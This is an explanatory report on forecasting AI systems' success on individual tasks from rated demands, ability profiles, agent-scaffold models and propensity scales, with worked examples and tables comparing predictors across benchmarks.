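### Three predictors

The first is a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Its inputs are an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability. Each tree uses a series of thresholds to sort the training items into groups. For example, a tree might separate out the items above step 3 for formal science, then split those at step 2 for logical reasoning. If a new item falls into a group of 60 training items and the system solved 15 of them, the tree's forecast is a 25% chance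 of success.

The second is also a random forest, but its inputs come from the item's wording. A method called GloVe gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts, and the group averaged the lists for all the words in an item. The average reflects the item's topic but not its word order.

The third is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that the group fine-tuned to predict the system's probability of success from an item's text.

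Each system had its own set of assessors, trained only on that system's results. The demand-based forest took about four seconds per system on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned Llama model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. These figures exclude the computing GPT-4o needed to rate the battery, and each new item needs ratings before the forest can make predictions about it.

### From familiar tasks to new benchmarks

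In the easiest test, the assessors made forecasts for new items from the same 63 tasks they had trained on. The demand-based forest had an AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. (These averages give more weight to more accurate systems, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002.) The fine-tuned Llama model ranked items equally well, but its calibration error was 0.04. The word-based forest had a calibration error of 0.03.

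The group then withheld whole tasks from training. The demand-based forest dropped to 0.81, the fine-tuned model to 0.79 and the word-based forest to 0.74. When the group withheld whole benchmarks, the demand-based forest dropped to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and Zhou and colleagues report that the other two models dropped much further. The ratings therefore give no advantage in ranking items on familiar tasks, a slight advantage on new tasks, and the largest advantage on new benchmarks.

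An AUROC of 0.75 means that, for a randomly chosen success and failure, the forest gives the failure the higher chance of success a quarter of the time. Suppose a system would succeed on 70% of a company's tasks, and the company gives it only the half with the best forecasts. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the system would succeed on about 85% of the tasks it is given, or about 91% with an AUROC of 0.84.

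No predictor could reach an AUROC of 1, because some results depend on luck. If a system can answer half the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, one in five of its correct answers is a lucky guess. A predictor that always identified which questions the system can answer would still have an AUROC of 0.9. Zhou and colleagues list other sources of noise, including memorized items, systems that answer the same question differently each time, and mistakes in the grading and the demand ratings.

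The figure for familiar tasks is less impressive than it looks. Predicting the same average accuracy for every item, the baseline the group mentions, gives an AUROC of 0.5, but using a separate average for each benchmark could easily do better. GPT-4o got 27% right on the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench and 99% on Date Arithmetic. If all 20 benchmarks were the same size, this method would produce an AUROC of about 0.81 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.88 for the demand-based forest. Much of the forest's success may therefore come from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones, which is less useful to someone choosing between two questions of the same kind.

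That shortcut isn't available for a withheld benchmark, because the forecaster doesn't have its average. However, the 20 benchmarks come from only nine papers, and some are closely related. MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA are all meant to test reasoning about the timing of events, so unless the group withheld them together, a forest could train on two and forecast the third. With so few benchmarks, choosing different ones could also have changed the 0.75 noticeably.

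### How much depends on the annotator?

Zhou and colleagues describe the two rival predictors as much larger than their own. But their demand-based forest relies on GPT-4o, a far more capable model than Llama-3.1-8B, to rate every item. Their tests with other annotators allow a fairer comparison.

| Model that rated the demands | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
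| GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

DeepSeek-V3's ratings were almost as useful as GPT-4o's, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. But with ratings from the small Llama model, the demand-based forest did worse on withheld tasks than a fine-tuned Llama model of the same size, which scored 0.79. Part of the forest's lead on withheld tasks therefore comes from using a more capable model to rate them.

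GPT-4o was also the easiest system to predict. It remained the most predictable on familiar tasks when either of the other models did the rating, so a tendency to give high ratings to items it finds hard doesn't seem to explain the result there. The choice of items may be part of the reason. Two language models graded GPT-4o's answers before the experiment, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the roughly 12% of items on which the two graders didn't clearly agree. They wanted to avoid wrongly graded results, but people who use AI at work can't discard tasks whose results are hard to judge.

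### Reasoning models on new benchmarks

The averages hide a large difference between kinds of system. These are the AUROCs for five of them, using DeepSeek-V3's ratings.

| System | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.876 | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.864 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| o1-mini | 0.859 | 0.839 | 0.711 |
| o1 | 0.844 | 0.804 | 0.673 |
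| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.834 | 0.810 | 0.709 |

On familiar tasks, the forest predicts success nearly as well for the three reasoning models as for the other two. On withheld benchmarks, its predictions are much worse for the reasoning models, and worst for o1, the most accurate system in the study.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why forecasts get worse on new benchmarks. First, a new benchmark may have few similar items in the training data. ChemLLMBench, for example, combines demands in a way that few other benchmarks do. Second, a forest can't extend a trend beyond its training data. If no training item goes above step 3 on some demand, the forest gives the same prediction for a step-5 item as for an otherwise identical step-3 item. They suggest that a training set covering all combinations of demands could make forecasts as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar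 ones, but this hasn't been tested.

The other reason is a shortage of very hard items. The best systems solve many items even at step 5, so their records contain few failures to train on. This could explain the result for o1, which solved 84% of the battery, but not the result for the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which failed 45% of the items and still had an AUROC of only 0.70 on withheld benchmarks. Llama-3.2-11B, which isn't a reasoning model and failed 54%, reached 0.78. Reasoning models may fail for reasons that vary between benchmarks and that the ratings don't measure.

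### Which ratings matter?

To find out which inputs the forest needs, the group removed some of them and trained it again.

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader dimensions, made by merging related ones | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| 16, without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
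| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The six most important inputs are calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualization, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. Zhou and colleagues ranked the inputs by shuffling each one across items in turn and measuring how much the forecasts worsened. On withheld benchmarks, the other 13 inputs add only 0.005 to the AUROC, although using just six raises the calibration error from 0.038 to 0.056. For o1, the six inputs gave an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.705 for the 16 in the table's fourth row. Extra inputs can make forecasts worse when a forest learns patterns that hold only in its training benchmarks.

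The result for six dimensions is slightly optimistic, because the group chose them using random forests trained on all 20 benchmarks, including those it later withheld. The choice also depends on the systems tested. Logical reasoning was the second most important input for the Llama models but wasn't among the top ten for the distilled Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue against dropping the less predictive dimensions, some of which have few demanding items in the current battery. Mind modelling, the least important input, might matter a lot for a set of negotiation tasks. That is a sensible reason to keep the rubrics, but this experiment can't show that prediction needs all 18.

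In the last row of the table, the predictions use only how unfamiliar, long and guessable an item is, and nothing about the knowledge or reasoning it requires. They still reach an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. The group takes this as a sign that memorization, bundled questions and answer options explain much of how systems score. The drop to 0.64 on withheld benchmarks suggests that these features work partly by indicating which benchmark an item came from. For example, if long items are hard in one benchmark and easy in another, a forest trained on the first will predict poorly on the second.

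Zhou and colleagues also trained a single forest on all 15 systems' results, adding the system's identity as an input. It had 15 times as much data but did no better, scoring 0.838 on familiar tasks and 0.735 on withheld benchmarks. It also can't forecast results for a sixteenth system, because a new system's identity gives no information about what it can do.

### A formula that needs no training

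None of these forests uses the ability profiles. To test whether the profiles can produce forecasts directly, Zhou and colleagues wrote a formula that compares them with an item's demands. For each dimension, it turns the gap between ability and demand into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

This is the Rasch curve, with the same slope for every dimension, even though the group's fitted curves have different slopes. The formula then combines the probabilities with a generalized mean:

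forecast = (average of pʳ)^(1/r)

The exponent r controls how much low probabilities pull down the average. With r = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which low values pull down further, and for very negative r it approaches the minimum.

The example at the start of this report had abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The gaps are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The table shows the combined forecasts for this example, which leave out unguessability, and the formula's results on the real battery with all 19 inputs.

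| How the probabilities combine | Forecast in the example | AUROC on the battery | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.12 | – | – |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 0.52 | 0.738 | 0.206 |
| r = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| Arithmetic mean (r = 1) | 0.67 | 0.741 | 0.137 |

Only the minimum predicts failure, as Zhou and colleagues did in their preprint. The three versions they tested all give the system a better than even chance of success, because strength in the other abilities partly makes up for the shortfall in the second ability.

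With 18 dimensions, a single shortfall lowers the forecast even less. If a system exceeds every demand by two steps, the geometric mean gives a forecast of 0.88. If it falls two steps short on one demand and exceeds the rest by two, the forecast drops only to 0.79, even though missing one essential piece of knowledge could make success almost impossible.

The best of the three exponents, 0.25, lies between the geometric and arithmetic means, which is weak evidence that a system's abilities partly compensate for one another. The three AUROCs differ by less than 0.02, and averaging can help even when abilities don't compensate at all, because it reduces the effect of rating errors. The ratings are whole numbers that can easily be a step too high or too low, and the minimum depends entirely on the dimension with the worst gap, which may also have the worst rating error.

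Comparing the trained assessors gives a second clue about whether a single demand can make an item nearly impossible once it passes a threshold. Logistic regression, a simpler method, adds up the weighted ratings before converting the sum to a probability, so a low demand on one dimension can always offset a high demand on another. With all 19 inputs, it scored 0.801 on familiar tasks and 0.710 on withheld benchmarks, compared with 0.838 and 0.747 for the forest. The forest may do better because it can represent such thresholds. But it can also represent other nonlinear patterns, so the difference doesn't settle the question either.

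The formula includes unguessability as one more value in the average, equal to the chance of a lucky guess. For a fully open question that value is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero too. Unless the group adjusted for this, the geometric version predicts certain failure on every such question, which would help explain its poor calibration.

### Forecasts from ratings and forecasts from profiles

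The headline results therefore support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles. They show that the ratings, together with thousands of a system's past results, can predict its success on new items. The evidence for the profiles is the formula's 0.757, which the group measured on the same battery it used to estimate the abilities. The comparable figure for the forest is its 0.838 on familiar tasks, not its 0.747 on withheld benchmarks.

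The gap matters to anyone who has only a published profile. If a system has a logic ability of 4.3 and a chemistry task needs logic at step 3, a buyer can apply the formula or simply compare the numbers. But the stronger forecasts require the system's item-by-item results and a forest trained on them. Zhou and colleagues published those results for the 15 systems in their study, but a buyer would have to run a newer system on the battery first.

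The formula ranks items fairly well for some systems, scoring 0.826 for GPT-4o with the best exponent. Its calibration error of 0.106 is the larger problem. A user can trust it to some extent to identify the riskier of two tasks, but when it forecasts 80%, the actual success rate might be 70% or 90%. An evaluator could correct this by comparing the formula's forecasts with a few hundred real results. The formula would then be a trained predictor, though it would need much less data than a random forest.

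### Tests outside the original group

Bean and colleagues, at Thomson Reuters, Oxford and Imperial College London, applied the rubrics to different systems and benchmarks, including those of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their Scales++ method estimated a system's total score from 0.25% of the leaderboard's items, with an average error of 3.2 points.

The method combines a weighted average of the results on the sampled items with demand-based forecasts for the untried ones. Each forecast is the arithmetic mean of 16 single-demand curves, so it assumes a lot of compensation. The weight given to the sampled results is:

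weight = bias² / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the curves have an estimated error of 3 points (the bias) and the weighted average has a sampling error of 4 points (a variance of 16). The weighted average then gets a weight of 9/(9 + 16), or 36%, and the curves get 64%. With 16 times as many items, the sampling error would fall to about 1 point and the curves' weight to 10%. The demand-based forecasts therefore matter mainly when the sample is small.

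Scales++ is useful independent evidence that demand ratings help predict success, but it's a weaker test than withholding benchmarks. It predicts total scores, in which errors on individual items can cancel out, and it always uses some of the system's results on the benchmark it is predicting.

For Scales++ Lite, a faster version, Bean and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict GPT-4o's ratings from the numbers that an open language model produces internally when it processes an item. The network rated the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes, and with 0.5% or 1% of the items, the resulting estimates were more accurate than those from item response theory. Much of what the rubrics measure must therefore be recoverable from a modern model's representation of the text. Averaged GloVe word vectors are a cruder representation, so a random forest given the modern one would be a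 stronger baseline than the forest Zhou and colleagues beat.

A language model can also estimate its own chance of success, but Zhou and colleagues cite work by Wout Schellaert finding that such estimates are no better than an external assessor's. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, one of those colleagues, had earlier helped develop assessors that share information between systems, so a new system needs to attempt fewer items. He and others have since built PredictaBoard, a test that scores a language model and its predictor as a pair. Zhou and colleagues say it could compare their assessors with others. For a convincing comparison, outsiders would choose benchmarks published after the assessors were trained and record every forecast before running the systems.

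## Do the scales extend to workplace tasks, agents and behavioural tendencies?

ADeLe's demand ratings cover text questions whose answers a marker can check. People also give AI systems work that takes hours, requires tools or has no single right answer. In 2026 researchers extended ability scales to coding agents, workplace tasks and tendencies such as risk-taking. They have tested the agent and tendency extensions on held-out benchmarks, but nobody has yet compared the workplace scores with results on real work.

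### Why text questions are the easy case

A text question gives the rater everything needed to judge its demands, and the system answers once. An agent works in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and seeing each result before it chooses the next step. The demands of its task depend partly on things the instructions don't describe. For example, "Fix this bug" could mean changing one line in a tidy program or searching through thousands of files.

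Agents that use tools can fail in new ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists choosing the wrong tool, calling a tool that doesn't exist, inventing a tool's output and making redundant calls. Tools can also make a task easier. If a calculator helps an agent with arithmetic, an evaluator can record this as higher ability or lower demand, and the gap between ability and demand will be the same either way. But an ability profile that includes the calculator's help will overrate the system on any task it has to do without one.

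Agents finish more long tasks if they can notice and repair their own mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. It will finish 36% of its tasks if it repairs no mistakes and about 60% if it repairs half of them. METR's time horizon reflects both how often an agent avoids mistakes and how often it repairs them, but doesn't separate the two. Questions that allow only one answer give a system little chance to show that it can recover.

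Open-ended work has no answer key, so markers need a list of what a good result should contain. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), agents marked against lists written by language models scored an average of 98.3% on writing tasks and 88.7% on data visualization. With so few failures, an evaluator can't find the limit of a system's ability. Human markers don't easily solve this, because they judge open-ended work inconsistently.

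### Separating a model from its scaffold

Coding tasks are the most convenient agent tasks to study, because programs can test the result. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted item response models to public results on four coding benchmarks. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the set of tools, instructions and other software around the model. They gave each part its own ability:

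P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

For example, suppose model A has an ability of 1 and its scaffold adds 0.5, while model B has an ability of 2 and its scaffold adds −0.5. Both agents total 1.5, which gives them a 38% chance of success on a task of difficulty 2. Model B with A's scaffold would total 2.5, so we can predict a 62% chance of success without testing that combination.

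The model's ability can be separated from the scaffold's only if models and scaffolds appear in different combinations. If every model had its own scaffold, one could shift ability from the model to the scaffold without changing any forecast. Few complete agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, so the group could link the four benchmarks.

For unseen combinations of model and scaffold, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 0.923 and 0.839. The model and the scaffold each had to appear separately in the training data, so the method can't forecast the results of a newly released model.

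The evidence that the two abilities are additive is weaker. On withheld results from SWE-bench Verified, adding them gave an AUROC of 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower of the two gave 0.937. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models together with specialized scaffolds.

A more direct approach is to vary the model and the scaffold independently on the same tasks, as the Corral framework does in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). An evaluator can then measure how much each contributes without relying on the combinations developers submitted.

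*CWE-bench* (2026) instead gives each agent a single ability score. Every agent attempted each of 250 security tasks four times, and a Rasch model placed the difficulty of 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability. The benchmark can therefore still measure better agents, but a developer can't tell from the result whether to replace the model or the scaffold.

### Forecasting agent tasks from ratings

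To estimate the difficulty of tasks that no agent has tried, Ge and colleagues had language models rate each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy a solution is to check. The estimate is a weighted sum of these ratings, much as in Fischer's linear logistic test model. The table gives the AUROC for these forecasts. The baseline uses only past success rates. The last column is an upper limit because it uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including those being forecast.

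| What was held out | Baseline | Rated features | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Some tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Some tasks from GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Some tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

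The ratings helped in every test, including those on whole new benchmarks. The 0.743 for GSO, a benchmark about making programs faster, isn't comparable with ADeLe's 0.75 on withheld benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues scored the forecasts for each system separately, whereas Ge and colleagues ranked the results of all agents together, so a forecaster could beat 0.5 just by knowing which agents were stronger.

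The best forecasts also used information that a manager with a new job for an agent wouldn't have. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the problem statement gave an AUROC of 0.786. Adding the state of the code, the tests and a reference solution raised it to 0.845, but someone with an unsolved bug wouldn't have a reference solution to give the rater.

Like Fischer's model, the method gives each task a single difficulty, so it can't predict that one agent will fail because of a particular weakness.

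### Profiles for the workplace

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) returned to profiles with several abilities so that they could match AI systems to jobs. They started with 18 capabilities that employers take for granted because most adults have them. This list differs from ADeLe's 18. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the demands of 19,535 benchmark items from 0 to 5. The two models' ratings barely correlated for prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned) or for attention and inhibitory control, so the researchers dropped both capabilities. They merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because items that were demanding on one capability were often demanding on others.

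| Dimension | What it covers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | facts and information | 6.25 | 5.73 |
| Language | communicating information | 5.03 | 4.93 |
| Information integration and control | working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 4.90 | 2.21 |
| Social cognition | theory of mind, empathy | 4.79 | 4.18 |
| Action planning and simulation | planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 4.25 | 0.03 |
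| Episodic memory | previous events | 2.67 | 2.98 |
| Instrumental reasoning | causal reasoning, seeing what things can be used for | 1.44 | 2.05 |
| Object permanence | knowing that unseen things still exist | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Each step up the demand scale multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, so steps 1, 2 and 3 have difficulties of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, the same numbers as in Michell's stretched Rasch scale. The ratios are a convention that Prunty and colleagues chose in advance, because one system's results can't determine the spacing.

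The model compares ability with difficulty by taking the logarithm of their ratio. The table gives abilities as logarithms, so this margin is the ability in the table minus the step. Suppose an item needs planning at step 2, language at step 2 and semantic memory at step 3. GPT-4o mini's planning ability is 1.03 before taking logarithms, and the difficulty at step 2 is 7.4. The ratio is 0.14, so the planning margin is −1.97. The margins for language and semantic memory are 2.93 and 2.73.

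To combine the margins, the group used a "soft minimum", which gives most weight to the lowest:

combined margin = −log(average of exp(−margin))

For GPT-4o mini this gives −0.89, much lower than the ordinary average of 1.23 but higher than the worst margin of −1.97. Ignoring a constant that the forecasting model adds to every item, the forecast chance of success is 29% for GPT-4o mini and 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

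The group chose this rule after trying to recover the known abilities of 20 simulated systems. For each rule it tested, it generated and analysed the results with that same rule, so the exercise shows that the method can find the abilities if its assumptions are true, but not that real systems' abilities combine this way.

The group also did not check the scale against human performance. It intended most adults to meet a demand at step 1 and only a small minority to meet one at step 5, but nobody tested the items on people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) addresses this problem for ADeLe's scales by converting demand ratings into estimated success rates for the world's population.

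The overall levels also depend on which systems are included, because the constant comes from all six systems in the study. Adding a seventh could shift every system's abilities, although the shape of each profile would be more stable.

### From abilities to suitability

The group surveyed employees in six fields, from warehouse work to programming, and kept 410 responses. Each person picked the five most important of 18 general work activities. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by choosing five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. To score how well a system suits an activity, the group averages the logarithms of the system's abilities, weighted by those points.

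Suppose employees give building rapport 50 points for social cognition, 40 for language and 10 for planning. GPT-4o mini scores 0.5 × 4.18 + 0.4 × 4.93 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 4.1. If scheduling gets 50 points for planning, 30 for semantic memory and 20 for language, the score drops to 2.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.8 and 5.0. (The points are invented, but the abilities are those in the table.)

These points measure importance, not demand. A pharmacist has to read labels, so reading is very important to the job, but the labels may be easy to read. The suitability score can't show whether a system meets the job's demands, and Prunty and colleagues say it is not a probability of success. They asked about importance because rating the demands of individual tasks across a whole organization would take too much work.

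Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities, mostly because of their planning and control. A single overall score would have given the same top two. Averaged over the six systems, suitability was highest for administration (3.47) and research (3.31), and lowest for long-term planning (2.50) and the use of physical tools (2.43). The group recommends using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, but not as a substitute for the pilot.

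The pilot is necessary because the scores can miss abilities that a task requires. For workers in customer service, marketing and human resources, the use of physical tools scored 3.76, higher than administration did overall. The systems answered text questions and have no hands, but the score can't reflect this because none of the 18 capabilities is physical. The profiles also describe models without scaffolds, such as software that keeps track of unseen events, which Prunty and colleagues note could make up for a weakness in object permanence.

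Their approach does have one clear advantage over asking experts what AI can do today. For example, *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates occupational tasks from 0 to 3 by how much of each task an agent available in October 2026 could do. Those ratings will need revising when agents improve, whereas a description of what the work requires can stay in use while evaluators measure each new system.

### Tendencies that can fail in two directions

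A capable system may still fail because of how it tends to behave. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) study these tendencies, or propensities, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Unlike an ability, where more never hurts, a propensity can cause failure when it is either too strong or too weak.

One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system might choose the third, and an overcautious one might choose the first. On their scale of risk aversion, this question has an ideal band from −3 to 1.

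They model the band by multiplying two S-curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper:

P = constant × 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (propensity − lower limit))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (upper limit − propensity)))

The constant makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band, and the slope gets steeper when the band is narrow, which keeps the probability near one half at each limit. With a base slope of 1, the formula gives these forecasts for three systems whose risk aversion the group measured:

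| System | Risk aversion | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | −2.79 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | −1.34 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1.10 | 49% |

How strong a tendency can be before it causes a wrong choice depends on the item. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does. Removing the upper limit from the formula turns it into the usual two-parameter curve, so an ability is a special case of a tendency, one that can't be too strong.

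Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (answering questions beyond one's knowledge). GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to rate each item's band on a scale from −3 to 3. To measure each propensity, the group wrote about 250 questions and kept them easy so that a wrong answer would seldom reflect a lack of ability.

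Instructions could shift most of these tendencies. The group told models to behave at seven levels, from strongly biased one way to strongly biased the other. For most combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher, though the correlation was only 0.12 for Nvidia's Nemotron on extraversion. A measured propensity therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and evaluators should measure it again when the instructions change.

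### Do tendencies improve the forecasts?

The group first tried 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer. It trained random forests on ADeLe's 18 demand ratings, then added the rating for ultracrepidarianism. For models without a bias in their instructions, the average AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.689. It rose by 0.017 for models told to be too cautious and by 0.019 for models told to be too confident. These tests held out individual questions but not whole benchmarks.

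A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including law school and college admission tests, and 12 models. When the forests had trained on items from all six, adding propensity ratings improved the AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When each benchmark was held out of training in turn, the average gain was 0.019, and ten of the 12 models benefited (p = 0.007). The ratings therefore helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where forecasts based on abilities alone tend to be weakest. But all 12 models answered the same six benchmarks, so the p-value is little evidence that the gain would carry over to other benchmarks.

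The forests used the items' propensity ratings, not the systems' measured propensities or the two-sided curve. The gain is therefore evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but it doesn't test whether the curve forecasts well. The group expects propensities to matter more for agents, on long tasks and in social settings, but has left those tests for later.

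## Does a profile predict better than a named level?

None of the prediction studies discussed so far compares named AI levels with ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues compared their demand ratings with several other ways of describing a task, but they didn't test how well a label such as "Expert" predicts a system's results. The evidence for either side is therefore indirect.

Within one system, a label necessarily has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives the same forecast for every task. Labels can score higher when a researcher pools results from several systems. Suppose an Expert system solves 80% of a set of tasks and a Competent one solves 40%. Forecasting 0.8 for every attempt by the first and 0.4 for every attempt by the second gives a pooled AUROC of 0.71, because more of the successes come from the stronger system. These forecasts help a buyer choose between the two systems, but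 they don't help someone who already has one decide which jobs to give it. With separate levels for each kind of task, that person could see that the system is better at coding than at law, for example, but not which coding jobs it can do.

### Levels for tasks as well as systems

Named levels predict best when the evaluator also assigns levels to tasks. For example, an "Expert" task could be one that requires someone at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. A system rated Competent should then usually fail it, and one rated Expert should have a reasonable chance of succeeding. This method also compares ability with demand, but on a single dimension with a few coarse steps.

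This ladder ranks tasks only by their ratings, so it puts them in the same order for every system, as the Rasch model does. A system's level only raises or lowers the forecasts. The order can differ between systems only if the method uses several abilities.

### The nearest evidence

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues test three simpler ways to describe a task, each using ratings from GPT-4o. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, has six levels that run from recalling facts to evaluating something against criteria. Miller and Tang's scheme has six categories of work, such as summarizing and technical assistance, and records only whether a task involves each one. The third description is a single rating of overall difficulty from 1 to 5, which they asked GPT-4o to give both with and without a written rubric.

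The table shows AUROCs for the untrained formula (with its best exponent, 0.25) and for random forests trained on each system's past results. The supplement's captions for the last two tests appear to be swapped, so the columns follow the ADeLe figures given in those captions.

| What the predictor knows about a task | Untrained formula | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
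| 18 demands and unguessability | 0.757 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 16 demands, without atypicality, volume and unguessability | – | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Overall difficulty, plain question | – | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Overall difficulty, written rubric | – | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Bloom's level | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Bloom's level and overall difficulty | – | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
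| Miller and Tang's categories | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Miller and Tang's categories and overall difficulty | – | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

The 18 demands score highest in every column, but the untrained column overstates how well Bloom's taxonomy predicts. Oddly, a formula with no training scores 0.700, while a forest trained on thousands of results scores 0.659 from the same levels. The likely reason is that the formula also uses unguessability and the forest apparently doesn't. Much of the 0.700 would then come from information about which questions are multiple-choice.

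The formula's calibration error was also lower with the 18 demands (0.11) than with Bloom's levels (0.48). If the group kept the formula unchanged, it averages only two numbers for Bloom's levels and can never forecast more than about a 6% chance of success on an open question, however capable the system is.

Unguessability also complicates the comparison with overall difficulty, so the fairest row to set against the single rating is the one with 16 demands. On familiar tasks, 16 ratings beat one by 0.10. On withheld benchmarks, which are the better test, they beat it by only 0.03. One crude question to GPT-4o therefore gets most of the way there. (Its calibration was worse, with an error of 0.09 on withheld benchmarks against 0.04.)

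The gain from extra dimensions also depends on the system. Zhou and colleagues report results for each model with 11 merged demand ratings, which on average did almost as well as the full set. These are the AUROCs for five of the models on withheld benchmarks.

| System | Overall difficulty | 11 merged ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.733 | 0.816 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.731 | 0.810 |
| o1-mini | 0.713 | 0.745 |
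| o1 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.710 | 0.704 |

The merged ratings added about 0.07 on average for the nine ordinary models and 0.02 for the six reasoning models. Part of even that gain may come from the answer format. The small gain for reasoning models weakens the case for profiles, because so many later systems are reasoning models.

The plain question also beat the written rubric in every test, so careful wording doesn't guarantee a better scale. Perhaps GPT-4o's own difficulty judgments reflect things that the rubric leaves out.

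### Why these baselines are not AI levels

The table doesn't show that a profile predicts better than the "Levels of AGI" ladder. Bloom's levels describe the kind of thinking a task involves, not how hard it is. Recalling an obscure fact about a rare molecule belongs on the lowest level, and a short evaluation of a familiar poem belongs on the highest. Miller and Tang's categories have no order, so a one-line summary and a summary of a 500-page report count the same.

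Overall difficulty is much closer to a ladder for tasks, but its steps run from "very low" to "very high" and don't refer to percentiles of skilled adults. The forest also learned from thousands of results how often each system succeeds at each step, while somebody who knows only that a system is Expert would have to guess those rates. The 0.699 is therefore a rough guide to how well a five-step task ladder could rank new tasks, and it probably overstates how accurate a person's probabilities of success would be.

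### The case for a single number

Levels would lose little if all of a system's abilities rose and fell together, because its overall rank would then carry most of what a profile could add. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, behind many systems' scores on many tests. Principal component analysis, a close relative, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between systems. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, that sum captures:

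share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For five tests, the share is 20% when the scores are unrelated, 60% when r is 0.5, and 92% when r is 0.9. Shares from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore not directly comparable.

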